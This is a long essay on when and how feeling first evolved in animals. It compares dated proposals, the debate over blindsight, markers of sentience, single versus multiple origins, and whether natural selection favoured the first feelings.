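The philosopher Walter Veit thinks one of the eight items on the list may have been enough for feeling to begin. In *Complexity and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2022), he argues that the others reflect what consciousness is like in humans, and that the first feelings were simple positive or negative evaluations.

Veit's argument concerns how animals choose what to do. When an animal can do many things, the number of possible plans grows very fast. With three possible actions at each of ten moments, there are 59,049 plans, and with ten actions there are ten billion. A plan's evolutionary value is its effect on survival and reproduction, which no animal can calculate. Veit proposes that animals instead came to rate their options on a single scale of how good or bad each one felt. An animal could then weigh thirst, fear and tiredness directly against each other,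 because each contributed to the same total.

Veit uses this to explain a puzzle in the fossil record. Animal forms diversified about 575 million years ago, and some later ones crawled on the sea floor. Most of the larger, mobile kinds then disappeared, and nothing like them flourished until the Cambrian, which he dates from 541 million years ago. He suggests that the earlier animals had gained more ways to act but had no efficient way to choose among them, and that Cambrian animals succeeded because they could feel.

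Fossils don't show whether an animal had such a scale, and geologists have other explanations for the disappearance, including a fall in oxygen. Veit's own evidence from living animals also somewhat complicates his argument. He notes that dopamine, which helps animals evaluate rewards, is probably at least as old as the bilateral body. Animals with bilateral bodies existed before the disappearance, so they may have had dopamine and died out anyway. Veit could reply that they lacked the rest of the system.

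Veit doesn't think feeling arrived suddenly. He thinks biology has few hard boundaries, and he treats soft corals, which can do little more than grasp, as a boundary case for thinking about how valence evolved.

The common currency is an older idea from the physiologist Michel Cabanac, who placed the origin of feeling much later than Veit does. Grinde (2023), in *Consciousness: A Strategy for Behavioral Decisions*, largely agrees with Cabanac. On this view, feeling began among the early amniotes, whose line split from that of the amphibians about 310 million years ago. Veit and Grinde therefore attribute almost the same function to the first feelings but date them some 230 million years apart.

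Grinde thinks that feelings are slow and use a lot of resources, so they benefit an animal only when it meets situations that inherited routines can't handle. Life on land was more varied than life in the sea. Early amniotes were also larger than the arthropods that had reached land before them, lived longer, and had fewer young at a time. They therefore couldn't rely on fast genetic change and had to adjust within a lifetime.

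Some of the direct evidence comes from Cabanac and his colleagues. They found that handling speeds up reptiles' hearts and raises their temperature, but doesn't have these effects in fish and amphibians. Amniotes also have many more dopamine receptors in the forebrain than amphibians. The temperature test now looks weaker, because zebrafish confined in a net later chose warmer water, which raised their body temperature by a few degrees.

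Grinde excludes octopuses and bees from the animals that feel, mainly because there are many ways to program a clever animal and he sees no reason why separate lineages should have evolved feelings. But if an octopus can behave as it does without feeling, a lizard probably could too. Grinde also grants that an animal could weigh its options without being conscious of doing so. This is a problem for Veit as well, because the need to compare thirst with fear explains why an animal would have a common scale for them, but not why it would feel anything.

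In Grinde's sequence, unfelt motivators turned into feelings, and experiences of sights and sounds came later. He expects this to have happened gradually, and he calls any line between conscious and unconscious animals "somewhat arbitrary". He allows that amphibians and possibly fish might have had rudimentary consciousness.

### What the dates are dates of

The table arranges these proposals from the earliest to the latest, with Humphrey's for comparison.

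| Account | Who felt first | Date | Trait relied on | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reber | The first cells | About 3.5 billion years ago | Being a living cell | No onset after the origin of life |
| Godfrey-Smith | Animals with bilateral bodies | No single date; important changes in the Cambrian | A point of view supported by brain-wide activity | Graded |
| Feinberg | Vertebrates, arthropods, velvet worms and cephalopods, separately | 560–520 million years ago | Large brains with many interacting levels | "Punctuated", over millions of years |
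| Veit | Animals with many possible actions | About 540 million years ago | A felt scale for comparing actions | Gradual |
| Ginsburg and Jablonka | Vertebrates, some arthropods and coleoids, separately | By the Cambrian in vertebrates | Unlimited associative learning | Grey areas likely |
| Cabanac and Grinde | Early amniotes | About 310 million years ago | Feelings that guide flexible choices | Gradual, according to Grinde |
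| Humphrey | Mammals and birds | About 200 million years ago | A feedback loop with attractors | Perhaps a few hundred generations |

Andrews and Miller would belong with the Cambrian group, and Lacalli with the amniotes as far as vertebrates are concerned.

The proposed dates differ partly because they are for different things. Godfrey-Smith and Feinberg date the first experience of any kind, while Veit and Grinde date the first good or bad feelings. A lineage that experienced colours 550 million years ago and first felt pain 10 million years later would fit both Feinberg's date and Veit's. But Veit and Grinde both think that good or bad feelings came first, so on their accounts no such lineage existed.

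Estimates also differ because some researchers are trying to date the first trace of feeling and others a well-developed form. Grinde's date of 310 million years ago depends partly on how much feeling Grinde thinks an animal must have to be called "conscious". If fish had a rudimentary form, someone who counts rudimentary forms should give an earlier date on the same evidence.

Unlimited associative learning is the clearest case of a late marker, because it is a package of abilities that is complete only when the last one has evolved. Suppose, hypothetically, that simple association evolved 600 million years ago, flexible values 560 million years ago, and the ability to learn across a gap in time 530 million years ago. The package would then date from 530 million years ago. If feeling began with flexible values, the marker would be 30 million years late, and if it began with simple association,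 70 million years late.

At least one part of the package may be that old. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018), Godfrey-Smith surveys which animals can learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. Almost every group of bilaterally symmetrical animals that biologists have tested can do it, including nematodes. If they all inherited the ability from a common ancestor, it is about 600 million years old, and a report of it in a sea anemone would make it older still. But it may instead have evolved several times. Learning by trial and error is less evenly spread among animals and probably did evolve several times. People can form simple associations without awareness, so this evidence doesn't show that feeling is 600 million years old, only that parts of the package could have been in use long before the whole.

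Babies give another reason to distinguish feeling from the full ability for unlimited associative learning. Jablonka and Ginsburg say that a baby can feel hungry before it can show such learning, because it hasn't yet built up the memories that the learning requires. They explain that selection for this learning has already shaped the baby's brain at birth. But the baby's ancestors presumably acquired that kind of brain a piece at a time, and nobody knows how much of it a hungry baby is using. An early animal with only some of the pieces might also have felt hungry.

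Some disagreements remain even after the questions are separated. Feinberg, Ginsburg and Jablonka think that fish have feelings, whereas Grinde cites evidence that they don't. Unless fish are borderline cases, one side is wrong about fish rather than just using words differently.

Only Humphrey proposes a number of generations for how long feeling took to begin, and his number is a guess. The other dates are far too coarse to show how quickly the last step happened. Veit gives about 20 million years for the burst of new body plans in the Cambrian, which is 20 million generations for an animal that breeds once a year. In that time, nearly 7,000 mutations that each take 2,900 generations to spread could do so one after another. Feeling could have begun within that period through a single mutation or slowly, through millions of generations of borderline cases.

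## Why might the onset have left no marker?

Feeling doesn't fossilize, so researchers who try to date its onset have to look for markers, observable traits that they take as evidence of feeling. Examples are image-forming eyes and the capacity for unlimited associative learning. If the last step to feeling was small, it may not have come with any trait that researchers could find today.

Fossils preserve shells, skeletons and occasionally the outline of a brain, but not the receptors on a neuron or the strength of its connections, which are the kinds of thing a small step might have changed. Even a fresh brain might not show such a change. The brains of the mice that lost a line attractor along with two kinds of receptor would have looked normal to an anatomist.

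Living animals are a poor substitute for fossils. The most useful comparison would be between the first feeling animals and their nearest unfeeling relatives, but both are extinct. In *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2017) warns against ranking living animals on a scale from lower to higher. They are the tips of a tree, and all have been evolving for the same length of time since their last common ancestor. The ancestor that vertebrates, insects and octopuses share was probably a simple worm-like creature, but today's worms also descend from it and may have gained or lost many traits since.

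Extinction can also make a trait look like a better marker than it is. Feathers distinguish birds from their closest living relatives, the crocodiles, but fossils show that many dinosaurs that weren't birds also had feathers. If unfeeling animals with large brains once lived alongside the first feeling ones, their fossils would not show which animals could feel.

### Seeing without sensation

Behaviour is hard to interpret because a lot of it seems to occur without feeling. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, notes that a rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid a noxious stimulus even when disconnected from the brain. He doesn't rule out that the cord feels something, but thinks it would be credulous to conclude this from the learning alone.

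The most famous case began with a rhesus monkey named Helen. In the 1960s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz removed her primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that receives most signals from the eyes. A year later she seemed completely blind. Humphrey, then Weiskrantz's student, knew that an older pathway from the eyes to the midbrain was still intact, and that frogs see with a similar one. He sat with Helen and offered her treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor. But she seemed unsure of herself, and when frightened she stumbled about as if in the dark.

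Helen could not say whether she saw anything. Weiskrantz next tested a man known as DB, who had lost the left half of his visual field after brain surgery. DB said he saw nothing there, so Weiskrantz asked him to guess. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, DB's eyes moved only roughly towards the place where a light had flashed, but he could point to it accurately with a finger, especially when the light was large. He also did far better than chance at telling an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one. DB was astonished to learn how well he had done. Weiskrantz named the condition blindsight, and Humphrey takes it as a model of perception in most animals.

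Blindsight may extend to learning from reward. *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* describes monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side, which searched by eye for a hidden target area. A visual cue appeared when they found it. The monkeys learned the location even when the cue appeared in the affected half of their visual field, but they stopped searching only when it appeared in the unaffected half. Animals can apparently learn from the consequences of their actions with little awareness of those consequences, which matters because some researchers treat such learning as a sign of feeling.

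### Is blindsight really blind?

Critics of the standard account of blindsight include Phillips, who argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that people with the condition do see consciously, but so poorly and strangely that they hesitate to call it seeing.

His argument uses signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can detect something from how readily the person says "yes". Suppose a flash raises activity in someone's visual system by an average of 1.5 standard deviations above its usual level. An unbiased observer would report a flash whenever activity passed the halfway point, at 0.75. A patient known as GY, who lost most of the right half of his visual field in a childhood accident, set his threshold about two standard deviations above halfway. Someone that cautious would report only about 11 per cent of the flashes. But if asked which of two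 intervals contained the flash, the same person could choose the one with more activity and would be right about 86 per cent of the time. A single weak conscious signal could therefore produce both the denials and the good guesses.

GY's answers also depended on the question. When Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth told him to press a key if he saw a bright patch, he almost never pressed it for patches in his blind field. When they told him to press it if he was aware of something, he pressed it for patches in large parts of that field.

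Michel and Lau reply in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that caution cannot explain everything. In one experiment, researchers weakened the images in GY's good field until he did equally well on both sides. He reported being aware of the images on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. Yet he was equally willing to bet money on his answers on either side, so he wasn't generally more cautious about the blind one. He did, however, lack a good sense of which of his answers on the blind side were right.

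Phillips points out that equal scores don't imply equal experiences. A colour-blind driver can read a traffic light by the lamp's position as reliably as others read it by colour. Michel and Lau answer that a vague awareness that something is there would not explain how a patient can tell what it is.

A second disagreement concerns still images. GY chose the right interval for these more often than his yes-or-no answers would predict, even after researchers allowed for his caution. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar discrepancy in two monkeys with damage to the visual cortex. Phillips suggests that GY's threshold varied from trial to trial, which would make his vision seem worse than it was when he answered yes or no. Michel and Lau accept that it may have varied, but ask why it did so only for still images, and suggest that GY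 had no experience of them to keep it steady.

Recent work suggests that complete unawareness is rarer than it had seemed. Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, tested eight people with damage to the visual pathways. All eight sometimes reported experiencing something in the blind field, such as a "feeling of movement" or a faint shadow, though four did so on fewer than a tenth of trials. The main task did not require them to guess about targets they hadn't noticed, so it doesn't show whether those four had blindsight. Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, report that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose among several levels of awareness instead of answering yes or no. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, had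 already reached a similar view of a patient known as GR.

It now looks too simple to say that these patients experience nothing at all in the blind field, but caution probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 43 and 3 per cent. After fifty years, researchers still disagree about what the patients experience, even though the patients, unlike nematodes, can talk.

Even if DB saw nothing on his left, he was awake and conscious of much else. Godfrey-Smith points out that people may be able to do each of several things unconsciously while conscious of something else, but this doesn't show they could do them all at once while experiencing nothing. He also cites Feinberg and Jon Mallatt's argument that such unconscious abilities are too weak to keep a fish alive in the wild. Helen's peanut-hunting partly answers that argument, but she had years of practice, and nobody knows whether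 she felt anything when she used her eyes. Blindsight is therefore weak evidence that a whole animal could live as rats do without feeling, though it is a good reason to distrust any single behaviour as a marker.

### What a marker is worth

Some markers are much better than others. Suppose that 20 of every 100 species in some group feel something, and that a certain trait occurs in 90 per cent of the feeling species and 20 per cent of the unfeeling ones. Then 18 feeling species and 16 unfeeling ones have the trait. If a newly discovered species in the group has it, the chance that the species feels is 18 in 34, or about 53 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before anyone looked for the trait.

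In general, if *p* is the chance beforehand, *a* is the share of feeling species with the trait and *b* is the share of unfeeling species with it, then

chance of feeling, given the trait = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The result depends heavily on the ratio of *a* to *b*. Near the onset this ratio should be close to 1, because the first feeling animals and their nearest unfeeling relatives had almost the same bodies and habits. If a trait occurs in 60 per cent of the feeling species and 58 per cent of the unfeeling ones, finding it raises the chance from 20 per cent to only about 21. Its absence lowers the chance to 19 per cent, whereas the absence of the better marker would have lowered it to 3 per cent.

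Collecting more markers helps only if they are independent, meaning that once we know whether a species feels, finding one marker in it doesn't make another more likely. Even then, a species would need 45 traits of the weaker kind to reach the 53 per cent that one trait of the better kind gives. Nobody is likely to find 45 independent traits, because closely related animals inherit traits together.

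A trait can be a good marker in one comparison and useless in another. The ability to learn across a gap in time might separate rats from jellyfish very well but fail to separate two neighbouring populations of Cambrian worms. The percentages here are also invented, and nobody can replace them with real ones yet, because counting how many feeling species have a trait requires knowing which species feel.

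### One origin or several?

Biologists often work out the history of a trait from which living species have it. To apply this to feeling, suppose that vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods feel, and that five other groups do not: echinoderms (such as starfish), tunicates (sea squirts), nematodes, annelids (such as earthworms) and bivalves (such as clams). Of these groups, tunicates are the closest relatives of vertebrates, followed by echinoderms. Nematodes are closest to arthropods, and bivalves are closest to cephalopods, followed by annelids.

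Feeling might have begun separately in each of the three feeling groups, which takes three gains. It might instead have begun once, in the common ancestor of all eight groups, in which case five must have lost it. Or it might have begun twice, once in vertebrates and once in the common ancestor of arthropods, nematodes, annelids and molluscs, with three later losses. The table gives the weighted total of gains and losses for each history, counting each loss as 1.

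| History | Gains | Losses | Total if a gain costs 2 | Total if a gain costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One origin | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Two origins | 2 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Three origins | 3 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

If each gain has weight *g* and each loss has weight *l*, one origin has a lower total weight than three when *g* + 5*l* is less than 3*g*, or when *g* is more than 2.5 times *l*. Two origins never have the lowest total weight.

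The less probable a change is, the more it counts against an explanation that requires it. Suppose each feeling lineage had one chance in ten of losing feeling. If we ignore the lineages in which nothing changed, a single origin is the better explanation only if an unfeeling lineage's chance of gaining feeling was below about one in 316.

An easy onset therefore favours several origins, because if many animals needed only one more mutation, it would be surprising if it had happened only once. But a small step may still be unlikely if it works only in an animal that already has several unusual features. A small step might also be easy to undo. A single broken gene can abolish pain in people, and bivalves have lost the head entirely. Even so, if a loss counts as much as a gain, three origins require 3 changes and a single origin requires 6 (one gain and five losses). A single origin is the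 simpler explanation only if a loss counts for less than two-fifths of a gain.

This assumes that the five groups feel nothing, which is disputed. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) lists nematodes and gastropods (snails and slugs) as priorities for investigation. If nematodes feel, a single origin requires only four losses, and it becomes the better explanation if a gain is weighted more heavily than two losses.

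A marker's absence is also hard to establish. Godfrey-Smith found no report of wasps learning from the consequences of their actions in a review of invertebrate learning, but then found a separate study that reported it in a parasitic wasp. *Can a marker approach exclude?* argues that what a marker's absence shows depends on how researchers chose the marker. If they chose it because it shows that consciousness is doing a particular job, its absence may be evidence that nothing is doing that job. If they took it from a theory, or from a likeness to animals they already think are conscious, its absence may not rule anything out.

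### Looking for several signs at once

Birch's 2020 proposal starts from what he calls the facilitation hypothesis, an assumption he thinks all the popular theories of consciousness can accept. It holds that when a person perceives something consciously, a cluster of mental abilities works better on it than when the perception is unconscious. Researchers can use human experiments to identify these abilities, then look for them in animals.

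One candidate is learning the timing of two events with a gap between them. In experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people heard a tone and felt a puff of air in the eye one second later. Only those who were aware of the connection learned it. Another candidate is quickly learning that a signal has changed its meaning. In a study by Travers, Frith and Shea, arrows predicted which side of a screen a target would appear on. People learned the rule within 100 trials and adjusted when it was reversed, but only if they had consciously seen the arrows. A third candidate is learning connections between different senses, though the human evidence for this is less clear.

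A sceptic could say that bees might do all of this without feeling anything. Birch therefore wants researchers to try masking techniques, such as showing a second image straight after the first so that people don't notice the first. If a mask stopped bees from doing all three things but left their simpler learning intact, that would be evidence both that the three abilities involve consciousness in bees and that the mask had blocked it.

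Bees have some of the abilities the test requires. They can connect a smell with sugar that arrives about five seconds later, though nobody has shown that they learn the length of the gap. In a separate experiment, bumblebees learned to wait longer for a reward that came after 36 seconds than for one that came after 6. Bees adjust easily when the rewarded colour is switched. Bumblebees trained to find food at a cross-shaped pattern of scent later preferred a cross they could only see. But when Birch wrote, nobody had tested whether masking affects any of these abilities, and he took no position on whether bees are conscious.

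The method relies on experiments that separate conscious from unconscious perception in people, so the dispute about blindsight affects it. If masks often leave a faint experience behind, the human experiments compare clear experiences with faint ones rather than with none. Their results could still help identify animals with clear experiences, but would be less useful near the onset, where the first feelings may have been too faint or too limited to improve any of the three abilities.

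A more practical approach is to check animals against several criteria. For the British government, Birch led a team that reviewed more than 300 studies of cephalopods and decapod crustaceans, the group that includes crabs and lobsters. The criteria included whether an animal has receptors for damage, whether painkillers change its response to an injury, and whether it will put up with harm to get something it needs. The team recommended that animal welfare law cover both groups, and a 2022 Act does so. Other researchers have since applied the same criteria to insects. In his precautionary framework for policy, Birch now counts adult insects among the animals that might realistically be sentient.

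These reviews are more convincing than any single marker, because a reflex might explain one result but is unlikely to explain a whole set. They are designed to help people decide how to treat living animals, and they don't locate the onset. Birch distinguishes the real edge of sentience from the point where we start to doubt whether an animal is sentient, and warns that the two may be far apart.

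### Measuring without an agreed theory

All of these methods share an underlying difficulty that Mikhalevich calls the measurement problem. To explain how consciousness evolved, biologists need to know which animals have it, but they have no agreed theory for deciding what to measure.

Starting from a theory risks settling the answer by definition. A theory that ties consciousness to the mammalian cortex excludes octopuses whatever studies of them might show, while integrated information theory counts a great many things as conscious. Birch finds a subtler problem with global workspace theory, on which a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, including those for speech and planning. That may be right for healthy adults, but other animals have only some of these systems. The theory leaves open how many could be missing before experience stopped,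 and the last step to feeling would fall somewhere in that range.

Starting without a theory has the opposite drawback, because it leaves researchers little reason to trust any marker. Mikhalevich discusses a proposal by Kristin Andrews to start with the features that make people confident that familiar animals are conscious, use them to find further markers, and revise the list as evidence comes in.

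The neuroscientist Anil Seth hopes that this sort of gradual correction will work as it did for temperature. Scientists began without a good theory of heat or a reliable thermometer, and used each to improve the other. The comparison is somewhat encouraging, but thermometer makers had two fixed points for checking their instruments, melting ice and boiling water. Consciousness researchers have only one secure fixed point, an awake human being, because there is no animal that everyone agrees feels nothing.

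If biologists knew what feeling does for an animal, they could look for it in lineages that had faced similar pressures. But Mikhalevich points out that to find out, they would have to compare animals that feel with animals that don't, which requires reliable markers.

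## Would natural selection have favoured the first feelings?

The very first feeling did not arise through selection for feeling, but it is less clear whether selection favoured feeling afterwards. Animals that felt something may have left more offspring than those that felt nothing, in which case selection kept feeling and refined it. Feeling would then be an adaptation, or an exaptation if selection kept an older feature for a new benefit. It may instead have been a by-product of something useful, as the navel is of the umbilical cord, or an accident that spread by chance.

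### Why damage hurts

Things that are good for us, such as eating when hungry and resting when tired, are usually pleasant, and things that harm us, such as burns, wounds and suffocation, are usually unpleasant. William James thought this match showed that feelings affect behaviour. Thomas Huxley had argued that they don't, comparing consciousness to a steam engine's whistle, which the engine produces but isn't driven by. Philosophers now call this view epiphenomenalism. If it were true, James argued, burning might just as well be delightful and breathing an agony, since animals would behave the same either way. If feelings do affect behaviour, selection explains the match, because an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and drown within minutes.

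Frank Jackson gave the standard reply in 1982. A polar bear's coat is heavy because warm coats are heavy, even though the weight doesn't help the bear. Pain might similarly come with useful brain processes without being useful itself.

Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, argues that this reply underestimates James, who knew about by-products and had ways of recognising them. James thought the fear of heights was a by-product because it varies enormously between people and does more harm than good in a species so well built for climbing. The pains that accompany threats to life are much more uniform. Klein illustrates this with a catalogue of pains by James's contemporary Grant Allen. In any culture, passing a gallstone hurts more than having chapped lips, and breaking a limb hurts more than losing a hair. The kind of feeling also fits the problem. For example,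 a sprained ankle hurts when you walk on it, and a shortage of sodium brings a craving for salt.

Biologists usually take this sort of complexity and precision as a sign of natural selection. For example, birds' eyes contain a structure called the pecten, which has an elaborate network of blood vessels. Biologists believed the pecten was an adaptation before they had a good explanation of what it did.

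However, the philosopher Joseph Corabi pointed out a gap in James's argument. Selection favours animals that keep away from fire, whatever fire feels like to them. It will make fire feel bad only if bad feelings drive animals away. If pleasure repelled animals and pain attracted them, selection would have made burns feel pleasant, and every animal would behave just as it does now. William Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, accepts this point, but he still calls James's argument formidable and thinks epiphenomenalists need to answer it. He adds that identifying pain with a brain process doesn't obviously help. Nothing we know about neurons explains why the process that makes an animal withdraw should be the unpleasant one.

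One way to close the gap is to say that pain repels because of how it feels, so nothing that felt like agony could attract an animal by feeling that way. Hedda Hassel Mørch has developed James's argument along these lines, and *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?* (2023) discusses her version while defending James against other critics. Many people will find it plausible that agony could not attract, but this means that feelings have powers of their own, which is much of what James was trying to prove.

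Even if James is right about people, his evidence comes from pleasures and pains that have had hundreds of millions of years to improve. The first feelings may have matched help and harm badly. They may also have inherited a good match from something older. If unfelt valence was already steering animals away from damage, and at some point it began to be felt, then damage would have felt bad from the start without any selection for feeling. (This still assumes that negative valence feels bad when it is felt.)

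Andrews and Miller extend James's argument to social pain, which is missing from the examples they take from Allen's catalogue. They reason that if feeling first helped animals stay together, isolation should be among the worst things an animal can feel. They cite Harry Harlow's infant monkeys, which preferred a soft artificial mother without milk to a wire one with milk, and adult monkeys that went hungry rather than give another monkey a shock. These results suggest that company matters a great deal to monkeys, but young monkeys depend on their mothers for a long time, so they are a poor guide to what mattered most to the first animals that felt anything.

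### The case for a by-product or an accident

Humphrey wrote that we can take for granted that consciousness evolved because it confers an advantage. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, call this a fallacy. They argue that selection acts on what an animal does and the resources it uses to do it. If two animals find food equally well using the same amount of energy, selection cannot favour one over the other, even if their brains use different methods and only one animal is conscious.

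Their alternative is that complex brains are useful and consciousness is either a by-product of them or an accident. Consciousness could still have physical effects on this view. The human cortex is pinkish-grey, which affects how it reflects light, but nobody thinks selection favoured the colour. So someone can accept this view without being an epiphenomenalist, although epiphenomenalists have to accept some version of it.

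Robinson, Maley and Piccinini propose three tests to avoid calling every puzzling trait a by-product. One is that a by-product must not be so harmful that selection would have removed it. Suppose an animal has useful horns whose bright white colour attracts predators. Selection will in time replace the white horns if the species can grow darker ones. Otherwise, the colour will last as long as the horns are worth having. Feeling could likewise persist despite being slightly harmful, provided animals couldn't have the useful brain without it.

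The second test is that the trait should lack an obvious benefit, a plausible way for selection to have produced it, or both. The third is that we should have at least a hypothesis about what the trait is a by-product of. For consciousness, they suggest a certain level of organisation in the brain, such as having enough closely connected neurons.

The second test is the weakest, because a trait can pass it simply because we don't know enough. The paper includes a good example, the vertebrate eye, in which nerve fibres run across the inside of the retina and leave through a hole, creating a blind spot. Biologists long thought this wiring was an unfortunate accident. More recent work suggests that it lets certain light-sensitive cells that help set the body clock sit where they receive enough light, so the wiring probably isn't an accident, though the blind spot is still a by-product.

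The paper's use of human blood types as an example of a trait without adaptive value is also doubtful, because people with type O have some protection against severe malaria.

There is also some evidence that people need consciousness for certain tasks. During complex partial seizures, patients may keep driving or playing the piano while apparently unconscious, but they manage only well-practised routines and seem unable to form new plans or make important decisions. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini reply that the seizure may disable consciousness and planning separately. Their reply is fair, and it would also apply to most other cases in which people lose consciousness and an ability together.

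If feeling spread by chance, some members of a species might feel while others felt nothing, just as some people have brown eyes and others blue. This is a reasonable description of a population in which feeling has only just appeared, though it is hard to believe about people.

### Is feeling part of what selection favoured?

In a typical adaptive account, Veit proposes that feelings gave animals a common scale for comparing actions. Mikhalevich points out that even if selection favoured valence, it may not have favoured experience.

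She illustrates this with feathers. Suppose that, because of some quirk of development, every feather on every bird were blue. The wings would fly just as well in any other colour. On the view that a trait consists of the features selected for a shared function, blueness would not be part of the wing, even though every wing was blue. To show that feeling is an adaptation, Veit would have to show that it contributes to what valence does, rather than just accompanying it as the colour accompanies the wing.

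Whether simple animals feel anything depends largely on what valence is. On one view, valence is the felt goodness or badness of an experience, so it is always felt. On another, it is the brain's representation of how valuable something is, which an animal might have without feeling it. Sea slugs and their relatives have a circuit that labels stimuli as rewarding or aversive. If valence is always felt and this circuit produces it, these animals feel something. The same reasoning might even apply to bacteria, which approach some chemicals and avoid others. If valence is a representation, sea slugs could have the circuit with or without feeling anything, and Feinberg and Mallatt suspect that it has too few neurons to produce feeling.

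Mikhalevich also describes a mixed history, in which experience might have begun as a by-product of valence and later become useful in making complex decisions. Only then would the two have become a single trait in the selectionist sense. This couldn't have happened if experience has no effects, because selection could not have acted on it. Other biologists divide organisms into traits according to what they are studying, and on that approach, whether feeling is an adaptation may depend on their purposes.

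Pober uses experiments on people to argue in *Non-Experiential Evaluation* that unfelt valence came first. Piotr Winkielman and his colleagues showed volunteers happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The volunteers reported no change in how they felt, but thirsty ones then poured themselves more of a fruit drink after happy faces and less after angry ones. In a second experiment, volunteers who had seen happy faces rated the drink more highly and put a higher price on it.

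Pober concludes that evaluation can work without being felt. If feeling uses more of an animal's resources than unfelt evaluation and does nothing extra, natural selection should have favoured animals that evaluate without feeling. He also argues that feelings are of limited use by themselves because they happen only in the present. An animal that relieved its discomfort yesterday by eating something needs to remember what worked, and a system that learns from rewards can store that information without feeling anything.

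The experiments are suggestive, but volunteers who report no change in mood may still have had a slight change they didn't notice. Like people with blindsight, they were also conscious throughout. Pober's argument about resources needs evidence that feeling uses a lot of them, which, according to Mikhalevich, nobody yet has. His point about memory seems stronger. Feeling would have been far more useful to an animal that could already learn, which again suggests that much of the apparatus came first.

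### The Sentience Bargain

Alonso and Schuck-Paim propose judging when feeling is worth having by comparing its disadvantages with what it adds to unfelt control. They call this the Sentience Bargain. The benefit of feeling is whatever an animal does better because damage hurts. Avoiding damage doesn't count as a benefit in itself, because an animal can do that with nociception and some simple learning.

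A disadvantage of feelings is that an animal needs circuits to combine information, assign values and let one need override another, and energy to build and run them. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy, but most of that energy goes to other things. The circuits for basic feelings may be a small part of a large brain, but circuits of the same size could be a serious burden for an animal with a few thousand neurons.

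Feeling might have helped animals learn better and choose better between conflicting needs. When researchers give hermit crabs electric shocks inside their shells, the crabs are less ready to leave a preferred kind of shell than a less preferred one. A fixed reflex would not easily explain this, but the crabs might weigh the shock against the value of the shell without feeling anything. Any benefit of feeling also depends on how the animal lives. Pain that teaches an animal to avoid a danger is of little use if the animal will die before it meets the danger again, or if it can respond in only one way.

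So feeling could appear in a lineage and later disappear. Fish populations that have lived in dark caves for many generations have often lost their eyes, and a lineage that evolved a short or very simple life might lose feeling in the same way. Frequent losses would support a single ancient origin over several separate ones.

Alonso and Schuck-Paim don't quantify the benefits and drawbacks of feeling. They worry that biologists who do so can adjust the figures afterwards to fit any result, and they treat the drawbacks mainly as constraints that can stop feeling from evolving. But people can adjust constraints afterwards too. If bees turn out to feel, someone can say that the necessary circuits take few resources, and if they don't, that the circuits take too many. The framework will be easier to test once someone can say in advance which circuits feeling needs.

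Most of the resources that feeling requires go to circuits that combine and compare information, and an animal may already have had these circuits because they were useful without feeling. The last step to feeling could then have been small, requiring almost no extra resources and bringing almost no extra benefit.

### Dolores and Mildred

A commenter on the Sentience Bargain post imagined two simple creatures, Dolores and Mildred, who are just like their unfeeling siblings except that they feel pain when close to starving. Dolores's pain is severe and Mildred's is mild. Neither has any other feelings, so even mild pain makes food Mildred's first priority, and the two look for food equally hard and survive equally often.

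The commenter asked why selection should prefer Mildred. Alonso agreed that it might not. If Dolores's extra pain has no disadvantages and doesn't change what she does, selection cannot act on it. He thought such cases were possible but probably not the norm, since very intense pain may involve more of the brain and body. The commenter also suggested that false alarms could be a disadvantage. If Dolores sometimes feels she is starving when she isn't, severe pain could distract her from a real danger.

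Suppose that one of the siblings who feel nothing, when close to starving, looks for food exactly as hard as Mildred and uses the same amount of energy. Selection cannot favour either of them over the other, and the same is true of Mildred and Dolores. Selection could favour the first feelings only if the change that produced them also affected what the animals did, how much energy they used or how well they developed. For instance, Mildred might keep searching for an hour after her unfeeling sister had given up.

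### How fast could feeling have spread?

Suppose Mildred can feel, and her siblings cannot, because of a mutation that arose in her population of 10,000 breeding animals. Each animal carries two copies of the gene, so the mutation begins as one copy in 20,000. If it has no effect on survival or reproduction, it has the same chance as any other copy of being the one from which all later copies descend. Its chance of spreading to the whole population is therefore 1 in 20,000.

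If each copy raises reproductive success by a fraction *s*, a formula derived by the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives the chance as

chance = (1 − exp(−2*s*)) / (1 − exp(−4*Ns*))

where *N* is the number of breeding animals and exp(*x*) is 2.718 to the power *x*. For a small advantage in a large population, this is about 2*s*. The table also gives the time a successful variant takes to spread, using the same approximations as the earlier estimate of 2,900 generations for a population of a million.

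| Advantage per copy | Chance of becoming universal | Generations to spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005% | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 18% | 200 |

A 1 per cent advantage makes the mutation about 400 times as likely to succeed as a neutral one, but it still fails 98 times out of 100. It begins in a single animal, which may die young or happen not to pass it on. Under the usual assumptions, a new copy with a 1 per cent advantage leaves no copies in the next generation about 36 per cent of the time. So some animals may have been the first in their lineage to feel and left no descendants that could feel, even though feeling was useful to them.

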